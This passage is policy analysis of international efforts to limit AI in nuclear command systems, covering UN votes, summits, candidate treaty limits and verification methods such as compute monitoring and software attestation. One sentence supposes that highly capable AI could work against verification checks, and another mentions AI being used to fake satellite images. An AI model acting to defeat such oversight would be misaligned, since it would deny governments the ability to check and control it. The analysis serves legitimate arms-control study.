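Sparing command systems would help most in a war but is the least likely to happen soon. Israel has made killing enemy commanders central to how it fights, and Iran would see little benefit in protecting Israel's leaders unless its own were protected too. Israeli leaders objected to a reported US-Iranian framework in June 2026 because it might restrict attacks on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli leaders unite against any US-Iran deal that restricts hits on Hezbollah*. They would probably resist a limit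 on attacking Tehran even more strongly.

A narrower rule might be possible. Israel and Iran could each privately promise the United States not to let automated cyber tools attack the other's missile-warning or leadership communications without a senior official's approval. The United States could make the same promise to both. Iran would have reason to distrust the United States as a messenger because it has bombed Iran twice, so Oman or Switzerland would have to hold copies of the promises. The United States could raise the idea in its talks with Iran, but it would need Israel's agreement separately because Israel is not part of those talks.

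## What can arrangements across regions add?

A technology built for one rivalry can alarm states in another, and two neighbours cannot solve that problem alone. Arrangements that include nuclear-armed states from several regions can address it. So far, these arrangements have produced public statements and a little useful information, but no known change in how any state uses AI in its nuclear forces. All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the UN General Assembly, but none voted for its first resolution on the subject.

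### One satellite network, four worried governments

Suppose the United States builds a larger network of radar satellites to track Russia's mobile missiles, with software that picks out the launchers. If a satellite passes every two hours, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 80 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 20,000 square kilometres. If a satellite passes every half hour, the launcher can get only 20 kilometres away, and the search area shrinks to about 1,300 square kilometres.

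Satellites in near-polar orbits cross almost the whole Earth, so this network would also cover China, though somewhat less often because China lies further south. American engineers would have to train the software on Chinese launchers, but China could not tell whether they had. It might respond with more missiles or with plans to launch on warning. India would then face a larger and more alert Chinese force, and might build its own radar satellites and tracking software. Those satellites would also pass over Pakistan. In the next crisis, Pakistan might move its launchers out of their bases early for fear of losing them, and Indian officers could mistake this for preparation to attack.

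A purely regional agreement would address little of the risk from using AI to track nuclear launchers. India and Pakistan could promise not to track each other's launchers, but India would keep its satellites for use against China, and Pakistan could not check what the software was searching for. An agreement between the United States and Russia might reassure Russia but would do nothing to reassure China.

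The chain is hard to demonstrate. Between January 2021 and January 2026, SIPRI's estimates rose by about 270 warheads for China, 34 for India and 5 for Pakistan. If each state was reacting to the one before it, the reactions shrank sharply from one state to the next. But the estimates are rough, and a state can also react in ways that warhead totals don't measure, such as keeping its missiles at higher readiness.

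India has shown that it dislikes regional frameworks. On 2 November 2026, India and Israel cast the only votes against a UN draft on regional control of conventional arms, which Pakistan and Belarus had proposed and 180 states supported. India cited cross-border security concerns, according to *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (The New Indian Express, 2026). An arrangement that included China would remove one of India's usual objections, but India would still distrust Pakistan.

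The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, is a partial precedent. Its more than 140 member states are supposed to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. The United States, Russia, France, Britain and India belong to it, but China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not. The code therefore leaves out two of the states in the example above.

### The resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported

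Mexico wrote General Assembly resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Mexico began consultations in July 2025 and kept the proposal modest, with no new body and no cost to the UN budget. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

The UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also wanted nuclear-weapon states to confirm in their published policies that no such system will start a decision on nuclear use by itself. In addition, it called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states could develop in existing disarmament forums.

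The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records. China, India and Pakistan abstained. Seven of these nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control in some form, and they gave different reasons for withholding support:

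- **Russia** called it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from strategic stability as a whole. It wanted the states with nuclear weapons to discuss the subject first, and objected that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Its statement is in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).
- **The United States, France and Britain** said the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. China's reasoning was similar.
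- **India** also thought AI could improve nuclear command and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. It added that states lacked a common understanding of some of the concepts.
- **Pakistan** argued that the text was too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. RSIS reports that Pakistan also wanted more recognition of how differently states manage these systems and how much they disclose.

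Some of these votes conflict less with the national promises than they appear to. India has promised that people will take the final decision, whereas the Assembly asked for oversight of the whole command system, including its sensors and communications. A government could sincerely make India's promise and still worry about what this broader oversight would require.

The Western complaint that the resolution gives too little attention to AI's benefits is accurate, at least for nuclear command. The text mentions that AI could help verify disarmament, but not that it could reduce false alarms or keep communications working. Australia voted for the resolution but also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained for the same reason. Switzerland voted in favour but noted that the text did not explain what is special about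 human control of nuclear weapons or how the follow-up work should proceed.

According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win wider support, and that the nuclear-weapon states still had not supported it. Mexico's concessions won no votes from the nuclear-armed states, but they may have helped with others, since Switzerland said the changes were among its reasons for voting yes.

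The resolution addresses its request for published policies to "nuclear-weapon States". India calls itself one, but Pakistan could reply that it is not one under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A later version could easily fix this weakness by referring to all states that possess nuclear weapons, without saying whether they are entitled to them.

### Did the vote achieve anything?

RSIS thinks the resolution is valuable mainly because it makes continuing discussion possible. ORF is more sceptical and considers the resolution limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

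The best evidence of an effect comes from India. On 3 November 2025, while explaining its abstention on the resolution, the Indian delegation told the Assembly's disarmament committee that people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It repeated this promise in Geneva in 2026. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that the resolution and the Geneva statement both express the conviction that human judgement must remain central to nuclear decisions. India might have made this promise anyway, but the vote gave it an occasion to explain its position publicly.

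Russia's first known promise of human involvement came in May 2026, five months after the Assembly asked for published policies. This promise is weaker evidence because Russia made it in a report to the NPT conference and may have been responding to that conference rather than to the Assembly. The statements in these two cases do not show that anyone changed a command system.

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026. It is not clear whether Mexico or any other state then proposed a new text, or the Assembly voted on one. A revised version that acknowledged the benefits of AI would at least test the Western powers' explanation for voting no.

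### The wider resolutions on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate series of resolutions on military AI as a whole. The first, resolution 79/239 of December 2024, asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them. The second, resolution 80/58, passed a year later by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed. China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so this broader subject divides the nuclear-armed states less than nuclear command does.

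The United States supported the 2024 resolution but changed its vote in 2025, after a new administration took office. Klare reports that it did so because it feared a first step towards "a global governance regime" for a critical technology. The change had little to do with the wording, which suggests that Mexico could not have won American support by redrafting its own text either.

Resolution 80/58 led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend. Delegates discussed the Maven targeting system, which American forces had used in air strikes on Iran earlier that year. Many participants worried that such systems leave commanders less time for judgement and make unintended escalation more likely. Some warned about AI in nuclear command,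 but most of the discussion concerned conventional war.

The proposals in Geneva ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful. Even so, the conventional focus helps because the satellites and software in the example above would probably belong to conventional forces or intelligence agencies, and a discussion limited to nuclear command would not cover them.

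### Summits and voluntary declarations

Some governments have tried to make faster progress outside the UN. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, without inviting Russia. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed its short call to action. A similar number endorsed the blueprint from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

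At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The new declaration had 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. It also encouraged states to share information about national oversight where their security allowed.

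Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Strained relations between the United States and Europe also made some delegations hesitate, so the fall in support does not prove that states object to concrete policies. Still, the principles were voluntary and left each government to judge its own conduct. If many governments would not accept even that, a more demanding text would probably get even less support.

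The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain if all showed restraint but fears being the only one to do so. A summit declaration does little to solve this dilemma when the main rivals have not signed it.

The United States launched its own political declaration on military AI at the Hague summit in 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it promise, among other things, that senior officials will oversee high-consequence uses and that forces can switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 states have joined, including France and Britain, but not Russia, China, India or Pakistan. The declaration may help allies agree on good practice, but it does not bring together the rivals whose fears of one another cause the nuclear danger.

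The European Leadership Network has proposed going beyond the Rome Declaration of July 2026 with measures such as notice of exercises. These would be easier to assess than general principles because other states could see whether the notices arrived.

### The P5 and the nuclear treaties

The P5 have met regularly since 2009 to discuss their responsibilities under the NPT. The meetings are somewhat useful for comparing terms and doctrines, but the promises made there have not always held during political conflict. In January 2022 the five leaders jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and then repeatedly made nuclear threats.

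In 2023, experts from the five countries discussed AI in confidential meetings funded by the US State Department. They also took part in two exercises about what might happen if one side believed its opponent had added AI to nuclear command. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that all five states valued AI for early threat detection and decision support. All five also stressed human oversight, though it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it.

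Saltini proposed that the P5 quickly agree on a moratorium on high-risk AI models in nuclear command, using a scoring system to decide which models counted as high-risk. She was most concerned about large language models, because they are opaque and unreliable. The P5 are not known to have adopted the idea. A P5 moratorium would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so in the satellite example it would cover the first reactions but not the last two.

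The NPT's review conferences can reach more states, but they need consensus to adopt a final document. The conference that ended in May 2026 failed to agree on one, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. These disputes are much older than the debate about AI, but under the consensus rule they can block agreement on AI too. The 2026 conference's most useful result on AI came from the national reports, in which the United States and Russia each described their policy on human control without having to negotiate the wording.

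The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 74 parties in October 2025, none of them a nuclear-armed state. Its first review conference was scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York. The treaty binds only its members, but it forbids them to assist anyone with activities it prohibits. They could interpret this as a ban on supplying AI for another country's nuclear command. That would give them some influence over companies on their territory, though few leading AI companies are based there.

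### Autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which can produce binding rules and includes every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. In November 2026 the parties agreed to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from Russia and the United States weakened the agreement and left open whether the regulations would be legally binding, according to CNA's article of the same title (2026).

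A large majority of governments want to go further. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* describes the latest General Assembly vote. But the Assembly cannot overrule the states that object in the weapons talks, where decisions need consensus. Rules from these talks could reduce the risk of incidents between uncrewed craft, but they would not cover software that advises a leader on nuclear use. They would probably not cover a nuclear-armed drone such as Russia's Poseidon either, because the talks concern conventional weapons.

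### How the forums compare

| Forum | Nuclear-armed states involved | What it can decide | Effect on conduct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All nine | Non-binding resolutions, by majority vote | India explained its policy; no known change in forces |
| REAIM summits | The United States and China attended in 2026 but did not sign | Voluntary principles | No known change in nuclear forces |
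| US-led political declaration | The United States, France and Britain, but not their main rivals | Voluntary good practice | May guide allies |
| P5 process | Five | Joint statements, if all agree | No known agreement on AI |
| NPT review conference | Five | Political commitments, by consensus | No final document in 2026, but useful national reports |
| Ban treaty meetings | None | Decisions for its own members | None on the nuclear-armed states |
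| Autonomous weapons talks | All except North Korea | Binding rules, by consensus | A plan for regulations by 2028 |
| Conference on Disarmament | All nine | Treaties, by consensus | No treaty since the 1990s; India used it to state its policy |

The Conference on Disarmament includes all nine nuclear-armed states and exists to negotiate treaties, but a single member can stop negotiations from starting. Disputes over other subjects have kept it from negotiating anything since the nuclear test ban in 1996. The General Assembly avoids this problem by voting, but the states that lose the vote can ignore the result.

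### Should the nuclear powers talk first?

Russia's view has some merit. Only the nuclear-armed states know how their command systems work, and they will not describe them in detail to 193 governments. The arrangements that have most clearly changed conduct, such as the US-Soviet agreement to notify each other of missile launches, came from talks between two rivals. Wider participation can also weaken a text, as when the United States dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration.

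Russia says talks among the nuclear powers should come first, but those talks are not taking place, which weakens the argument. Russia and the United States hold no regular arms control talks. Russia could raise AI in the dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen, but that dialogue includes only three of the nine nuclear-armed states and leaves out India and Pakistan. A meeting of all nine would be hard to arrange because China is reluctant to treat India as a nuclear-weapon state.

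States without nuclear weapons also affect the risks that the talks would address. Ukraine has attacked Russian bombers and radars, and South Korea has its Kill Chain plan. Greenland and Australia host parts of the American early-warning network. An agreement among the nuclear powers would not bind any of these governments, though its success might depend on what they do.

Russia is therefore probably right about where to discuss the details of nuclear command, but that is a poor reason to keep the subject out of the Assembly. The Assembly could ask every state with nuclear weapons to answer the same few questions. Does a person check an AI-generated warning against other evidence before it reaches the leader? Would the state ever use nuclear weapons solely because of such a warning? What does the state mean by "human control"?

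Each government could reply separately, so India and Pakistan would not have to sign anything together and China would not have to recognise India's status. Israel would almost certainly decline, and other states could give false or empty answers. But if one state answered vaguely and its rival answered precisely, diplomats would have something specific to ask about. Asking whose mobile launchers each state's software can track would do more to address the chain from Washington to Islamabad, but governments would be least willing to answer that question.

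## Could limits on military AI be binding and verified?

A ban on nuclear-armed drones could be binding, and governments could verify it mostly with methods they have used for decades. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons could also be legally binding, but there is no known way for a rival to confirm that a state is obeying it. Other limits on what software does would be at least as hard to check.

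Some treaties bind states without any means of checking compliance, while satellites can sometimes confirm that a state is keeping a promise that has no legal force. CNAS's *AI and Arms Control* argues that a total ban on military AI is probably infeasible because the technology has so many civilian uses, but that bans on particular military uses may be possible. It cites the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently as a remarkably successful example.

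### Five candidate limits

SIPRI recommends that nuclear-armed states identify the specific attributes of AI systems that they find destabilising. Five limits are plausible candidates, and each needs an exact definition:

- **No AI authority to launch:** Software may not order the use of a nuclear weapon, or release one, unless an authorised person has decided on that use. Software could still transmit the order. Russia's Perimetr would be legal if the officers in its bunker really do take the last step.
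- **No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms:** No state may put a nuclear warhead on an uncrewed aircraft, ship or underwater vehicle. The text would have to exempt ballistic and cruise missiles, which also travel without a crew.
- **No interference with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3):** The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which followed three years of talks among experts from the P5 countries, offers some wording. Parties would not use AI to disrupt one another's nuclear capabilities or gain unauthorised access to them, would not spread corrupted training data, and would not mount cyberattacks on NC3 or crisis lines.
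- **Restraint in tracking:** No state may use AI or autonomous craft to follow another state's missile submarines or mobile launchers continuously in peacetime. Occasional observation would stay legal, since states need it to count each other's weapons.
- **Limits on training:** No company or government may train an AI model with more than an agreed amount of computing power unless it carries out agreed safety tests.

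A ban on interference with NC3 would need to define the term. According to SIPRI, in China it refers mainly to software used in technical command systems, whereas the American definition includes the infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. The two governments could therefore sign the same ban but understand it to cover different systems.

| Limit | Do rivals share an interest in it? | How might a breach come to light? | What would inspection expose? |
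|---|---|---|---|
| No AI authority to launch | Yes, except perhaps a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike | A defector, a leak or an accident | The route of a launch order, and how to block it |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | Mostly, but Russia and North Korea would have to give something up | Satellite images of tests, bases and special submarines | The vehicle's design, and the warhead's unless shielded |
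| No interference with NC3 | In peacetime, yes; in war, each may want to attack | The victim finds the intrusion, if it can | The victim's weak points |
| Restraint in tracking | Uneven: the state with the more vulnerable force gains most | Uncrewed vessels are partly visible; software is not | Sensors and intelligence methods |
| Limits on training | Weak while the United States and China compete | Large data centres are visible; their computations are not | Commercial and military secrets |

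### Enough monitoring, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom limit their weapons because inspectors with enough access to verify compliance would also learn how to attack the state they were inspecting. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain the rarity, the paper argues, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

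In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches and can respond with weapons or war. A deal would spare both sides the cost, but monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming. It must also reveal so little else that the watching state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

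Leaving aside the model's discount for future gains, a state has no reason to cheat secretly if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, G is the gain from succeeding rather than being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

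Suppose S is 4 and G is 10. If cheating means building ships, which is slow and expensive, λ might be 0.2 and k 0.4, and monitoring has to catch 25 per cent of attempts. If cheating means rewriting software, λ might be 0.3 and k only 0.1, and monitoring has to catch 61 per cent. Software therefore needs closer monitoring, although it is much harder to see.

History fits the argument fairly well. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new ones. The same governments failed to limit air forces. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces because he thought the inspections would help the United States overthrow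 him, but American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons.

Negotiators can sometimes make inspection less revealing. When negotiating the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one Soviet plant, a sensor would identify any banned missile leaving the site without revealing the details of permitted ones.

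### A launch program and a nuclear drone

If two states banned AI from launching nuclear weapons and let inspectors visit a command bunker, the inspectors could watch two officers check a practice order and turn their keys. This would prove that people can launch the missiles, but not that a computer elsewhere can't send the same order if the bunker goes silent. To rule that out, inspectors would have to trace every link from the warning sensors to the launchers and read the software on each machine. An enemy could use their notes to learn which links to cut, and a technician could install a different program the day after the inspectors left.

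No inspection would be both thorough enough and safe enough. The Future of Life Institute concedes much the same, noting that algorithms, unlike missiles and nuclear facilities, are invisible.

A nuclear-armed drone is a physical object that can be observed and inspected. Russia's Poseidon is reportedly about 20 metres long and needs special submarines, piers and sea trials, all of which satellites or ships can observe. Inspectors could count the vehicles at a base. They could also use a neutron detector to check any that Russia declared non-nuclear, as New START allowed for other equipment. This would show whether a warhead was present without revealing its design.

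Monitoring would not have to be perfect either. Coe and Vaynman point out that a violation matters less when it has less effect on the military balance. Russia has thousands of other usable warheads, so three hidden Poseidons would add little to its ability to destroy the United States.

The ban would still be hard to verify for some weapons. North Korea says it has tested a nuclear-capable underwater drone, the Haeil. The drone is much smaller than Poseidon, and North Korea would be unlikely to let inspectors see it. The US Air Force has said that the design of its B-21 bomber leaves open the possibility of uncrewed flight. A treaty could require a crew on board whenever a bomber carries nuclear weapons, but outsiders would struggle to check compliance during a crisis.

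Politics may be a bigger obstacle than inspection. Russia presents Poseidon as a way around American missile defences and would want something in return for giving it up. A ban on new types, with a cap on Poseidon, would be easier to negotiate. It would also stop other states from copying the idea while few have invested in it.

### Hackers, trackers and training runs

A ban on interference with NC3 is unusual in that each state can monitor its own networks for violations, without admitting inspectors. But a state that finds an intruder may be unable to prove who was responsible. To accuse a rival convincingly, it would have to reveal how it detected the intrusion, which would help future intruders avoid detection. The Future of Life Institute's wording also depends on an "intent to cause harm", which is seldom clear from an intrusion.

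Restraint in tracking is the least promising of the five limits. It would most benefit states that rely on mobile missiles, and the institute names China in particular, since the other four P5 states depend more on submarines. The United States would give up an advantage and could not tell whether China had done the same. Negotiators would do better to limit visible things, such as the number of uncrewed vessels searching for submarines in a given sea.

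Limits on training would do little about AI that already exists. Suppose a treaty covered any training run that used 10,000 specialised chips for 90 days. A program that classifies radar signals might need 64 chips for five days, about 1/2,800 as much computing. It would fall far below any workable threshold, even though it could produce a false warning that starts a war. A training limit makes more sense against future models that could break into command networks on their own. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) points out that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

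### Why governments wait

Governments mostly negotiate about weapons that at least one of them already has. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, working paper, last revised May 2026) attributes this to secrecy. A state that leads in a new technology keeps it secret to stop others copying it, but secrecy also makes it hard to judge who is ahead and by how much. By the time the leader learns that rivals are close behind, the technology is usually emerging or already deployed, and the leader is caught in a competition it cannot win. Only an unusually far-sighted state that has reason to think its lead will be short will want limits early.

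Perry World House, citing Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*, adds that states want to keep flexibility in the early stages of adopting a technology. Both motives apply to AI that tracks missiles. American officials will not trade away a lead they believe will last, and China's secrecy makes it hard to persuade them that the lead is temporary.

Early limits do sometimes succeed. Canfil tests his argument on weapons that change the weather and on deep-sea launch systems, and states later banned versions of both. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, and the United States, Russia, Britain, China and India have all joined it. The treaty is a natural model for a ban on nuclear-armed drones because it ruled out a way of basing weapons before any state depended on it. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, has already made such an early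 ban harder.

Domestic politics may also affect the timing. According to *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, Vaynman found that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

### Ways of checking

**Monitoring observable hardware** is the most mature method. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure of a proposed American-Soviet freeze in 1964, and the success of similar talks a few years later, largely to better satellites. The same method could support limits on the weapons that AI would help to fire. The Arms Control Association proposes that the P5 freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers: fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, and about 96 for France and Britain together. Satellites could check most of this without inspectors needing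 to examine any code.

**Procedural demonstrations** let a state show that it is keeping to a limit without a treaty partner. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) proposes that a state limit its deployed silo-based missiles and show from time to time that some silos are empty. The state would first publish an encrypted declaration. Public random numbers would then help select a silo, which the state would open to passing satellites.

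A few such checks can be enough to detect cheating. Suppose a state declares 100 silos empty but has hidden missiles in 20 of them. Five random checks would have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and ten checks would have a 90 per cent chance.

Patton and Podvig also suggest placing barriers and radar reflectors outside warhead stores, so that satellites would detect any movement of the warheads. Russia could use this to show that Poseidon's warheads were in storage. The tools exist, but the procedures still need field trials. For AI launch authority, the Arms Control Association wants states to guarantee that warning computers have no physical connection to launch consoles. A demonstration could show this separation, but only for the equipment on display.

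**Software attestation** is far less mature for this purpose. A chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the program it is running and signs it with a key stored in the hardware. An inspector then compares that fingerprint with the one for an approved program. Commercial computers already use versions of this, but the inspector has to trust the chip, and no nuclear-armed state would install a rival's chip in its command system. The fingerprint also shows only which program is running on that machine, not whether a second machine is running a different one or what a machine-learning model will do in a crisis.

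**Information barriers** come from warhead inspection. An instrument takes a sensitive measurement but displays only a yes-or-no result, such as whether an object matches a known warhead. The 1987 treaty's sensor used a similar but simpler approach, and researchers have since worked on more advanced designs. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a mathematical version, in which a state would keep a sealed digital record for each warhead and prove that the records as a whole obeyed a limit without opening any of them.

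If each record included the type of delivery vehicle, a state could prove that it had assigned no warhead to a drone. The records could omit a warhead, so occasional physical checks would still be necessary. An equivalent information barrier for AI might test a secret program and report only whether it ever issued a launch command. No existing test can show this for every situation, so the result would provide little assurance.

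**Monitoring of computing power** would work only for large models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied projects that use thousands of chips for several months and identified six largely independent ways of checking them:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure electricity use and similar signals
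- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Inspectors would check declarations about data centres against these sources, then look for undeclared data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a similar system for civilian nuclear material, in which states report what they hold and international inspectors check the accounts.

Baker and colleagues found that a determined state could probably still get around the technical verification methods, many of which nobody has built or tested under pressure. Whistleblower programmes are closest to ready, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Verification may also get harder with time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly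 capable AI working against them.

### AI as a treaty monitor

AI can also help enforce limits on other weapons. Intelligence agencies have more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and software can search them for new silos, preparations for a missile test or vehicles outside a warhead store. It can pick out a small nuclear explosion from large amounts of earthquake data.

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Jane Vaynman nevertheless expected AI to make agreements less likely overall. An inspected state knows what a fixed camera pointed at one door will record, but it cannot know what a rival's software might infer by combining a harmless detail with many others. The rival could reassure it only by explaining the algorithm, which is itself secret. A cheating state can also use AI to fake satellite images or to alter an object so that software misidentifies it. A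 fake that goes undetected for only a few days could hide a short exercise.

AI has become much more capable since Vaynman wrote. It can now detect more violations, but it can also extract more information from whatever inspectors collect, so the risk that most worried her has probably grown.

Monitoring also conflicts with limits on tracking, because software that counts mobile missiles can help to target them. But inspectors need only occasional images, while an attacker needs to know where every launcher is at the moment of firing. The American-Soviet treaty of 1991 relied on this difference. On request, each side had to display some of its mobile launchers in the open for satellites to count, and could then hide them again. Two states could revive such displays and agree to analyse the commercial images with the same published program, so that neither could dispute how the other had reached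 its total.

### Are unverifiable pledges worthless?

NIPP (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that opponents with hostile aims will not give up capabilities they consider critical. It says the US government becomes so attached to agreements that it hesitates to call out violations and keeps complying long after the other side has stopped. An unverifiable promise would make this worse, since there would seldom be clear evidence to act on. CSET's *AI Verification*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more favourable to rules on AI but also says they need a way to verify compliance.

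The objection that a rival could cheat in secret is strong when cheating would give the rival an advantage. If the United States stopped tracking Chinese launchers while China secretly tracked American submarines, the United States would be worse off for complying. The objection is much weaker against a rule that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who keeps that decision loses nothing if a rival lets a machine decide, and would be unwise to do the same.

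AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to let AI make the most important decision of their lives, whether to use nuclear weapons. If so, states would gain little by cheating on a ban on delegating that decision to AI and, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, even poor monitoring may be enough.

Vanity may not always stop leaders from handing the launch decision to a machine. A leader who expects to die in a first strike may want a machine that retaliates afterwards, and North Korea's law on automatic strikes suggests that Kim Jong Un has thought about this. Even when vanity keeps the final decision with a leader, it doesn't keep AI out of the warnings and advice that inform that decision.

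Some weakly verified promises have been kept. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each pledged to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships, without a treaty or inspections. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States did so, because anyone can follow its military planning and purchases. They are much less confident about Russia, but think it probably did too. An unverified pledge is therefore more reassuring from an open government than from a secretive one, and Russia, China and North Korea are among the states whose pledges on AI would matter most.

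The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly a ban without inspections can fail. It prohibited an entire class of weapons, but a party that suspected a violation could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, signed it, and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

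Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme came to light after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled the country. Both cases support Baker and colleagues' interest in whistleblowers, but the Soviet evidence arrived more than 15 years late.

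Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but Coe and Vaynman's two requirements again conflicted. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets.

Limits on software, like limits on biological weapons, are harder to verify than limits on battleships, because the same data centre or laboratory can serve peaceful and military purposes and a small team can hide its work. Drafters of a treaty against giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons could still learn from the failures of the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty could set up a standing commission where states must answer questions about suspicious incidents, with no veto for the accused state, and it could protect people who report a breach. Each party would also have to keep its nuclear forces safe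 against a rival that had broken the ban, since it might not discover the breach for years.
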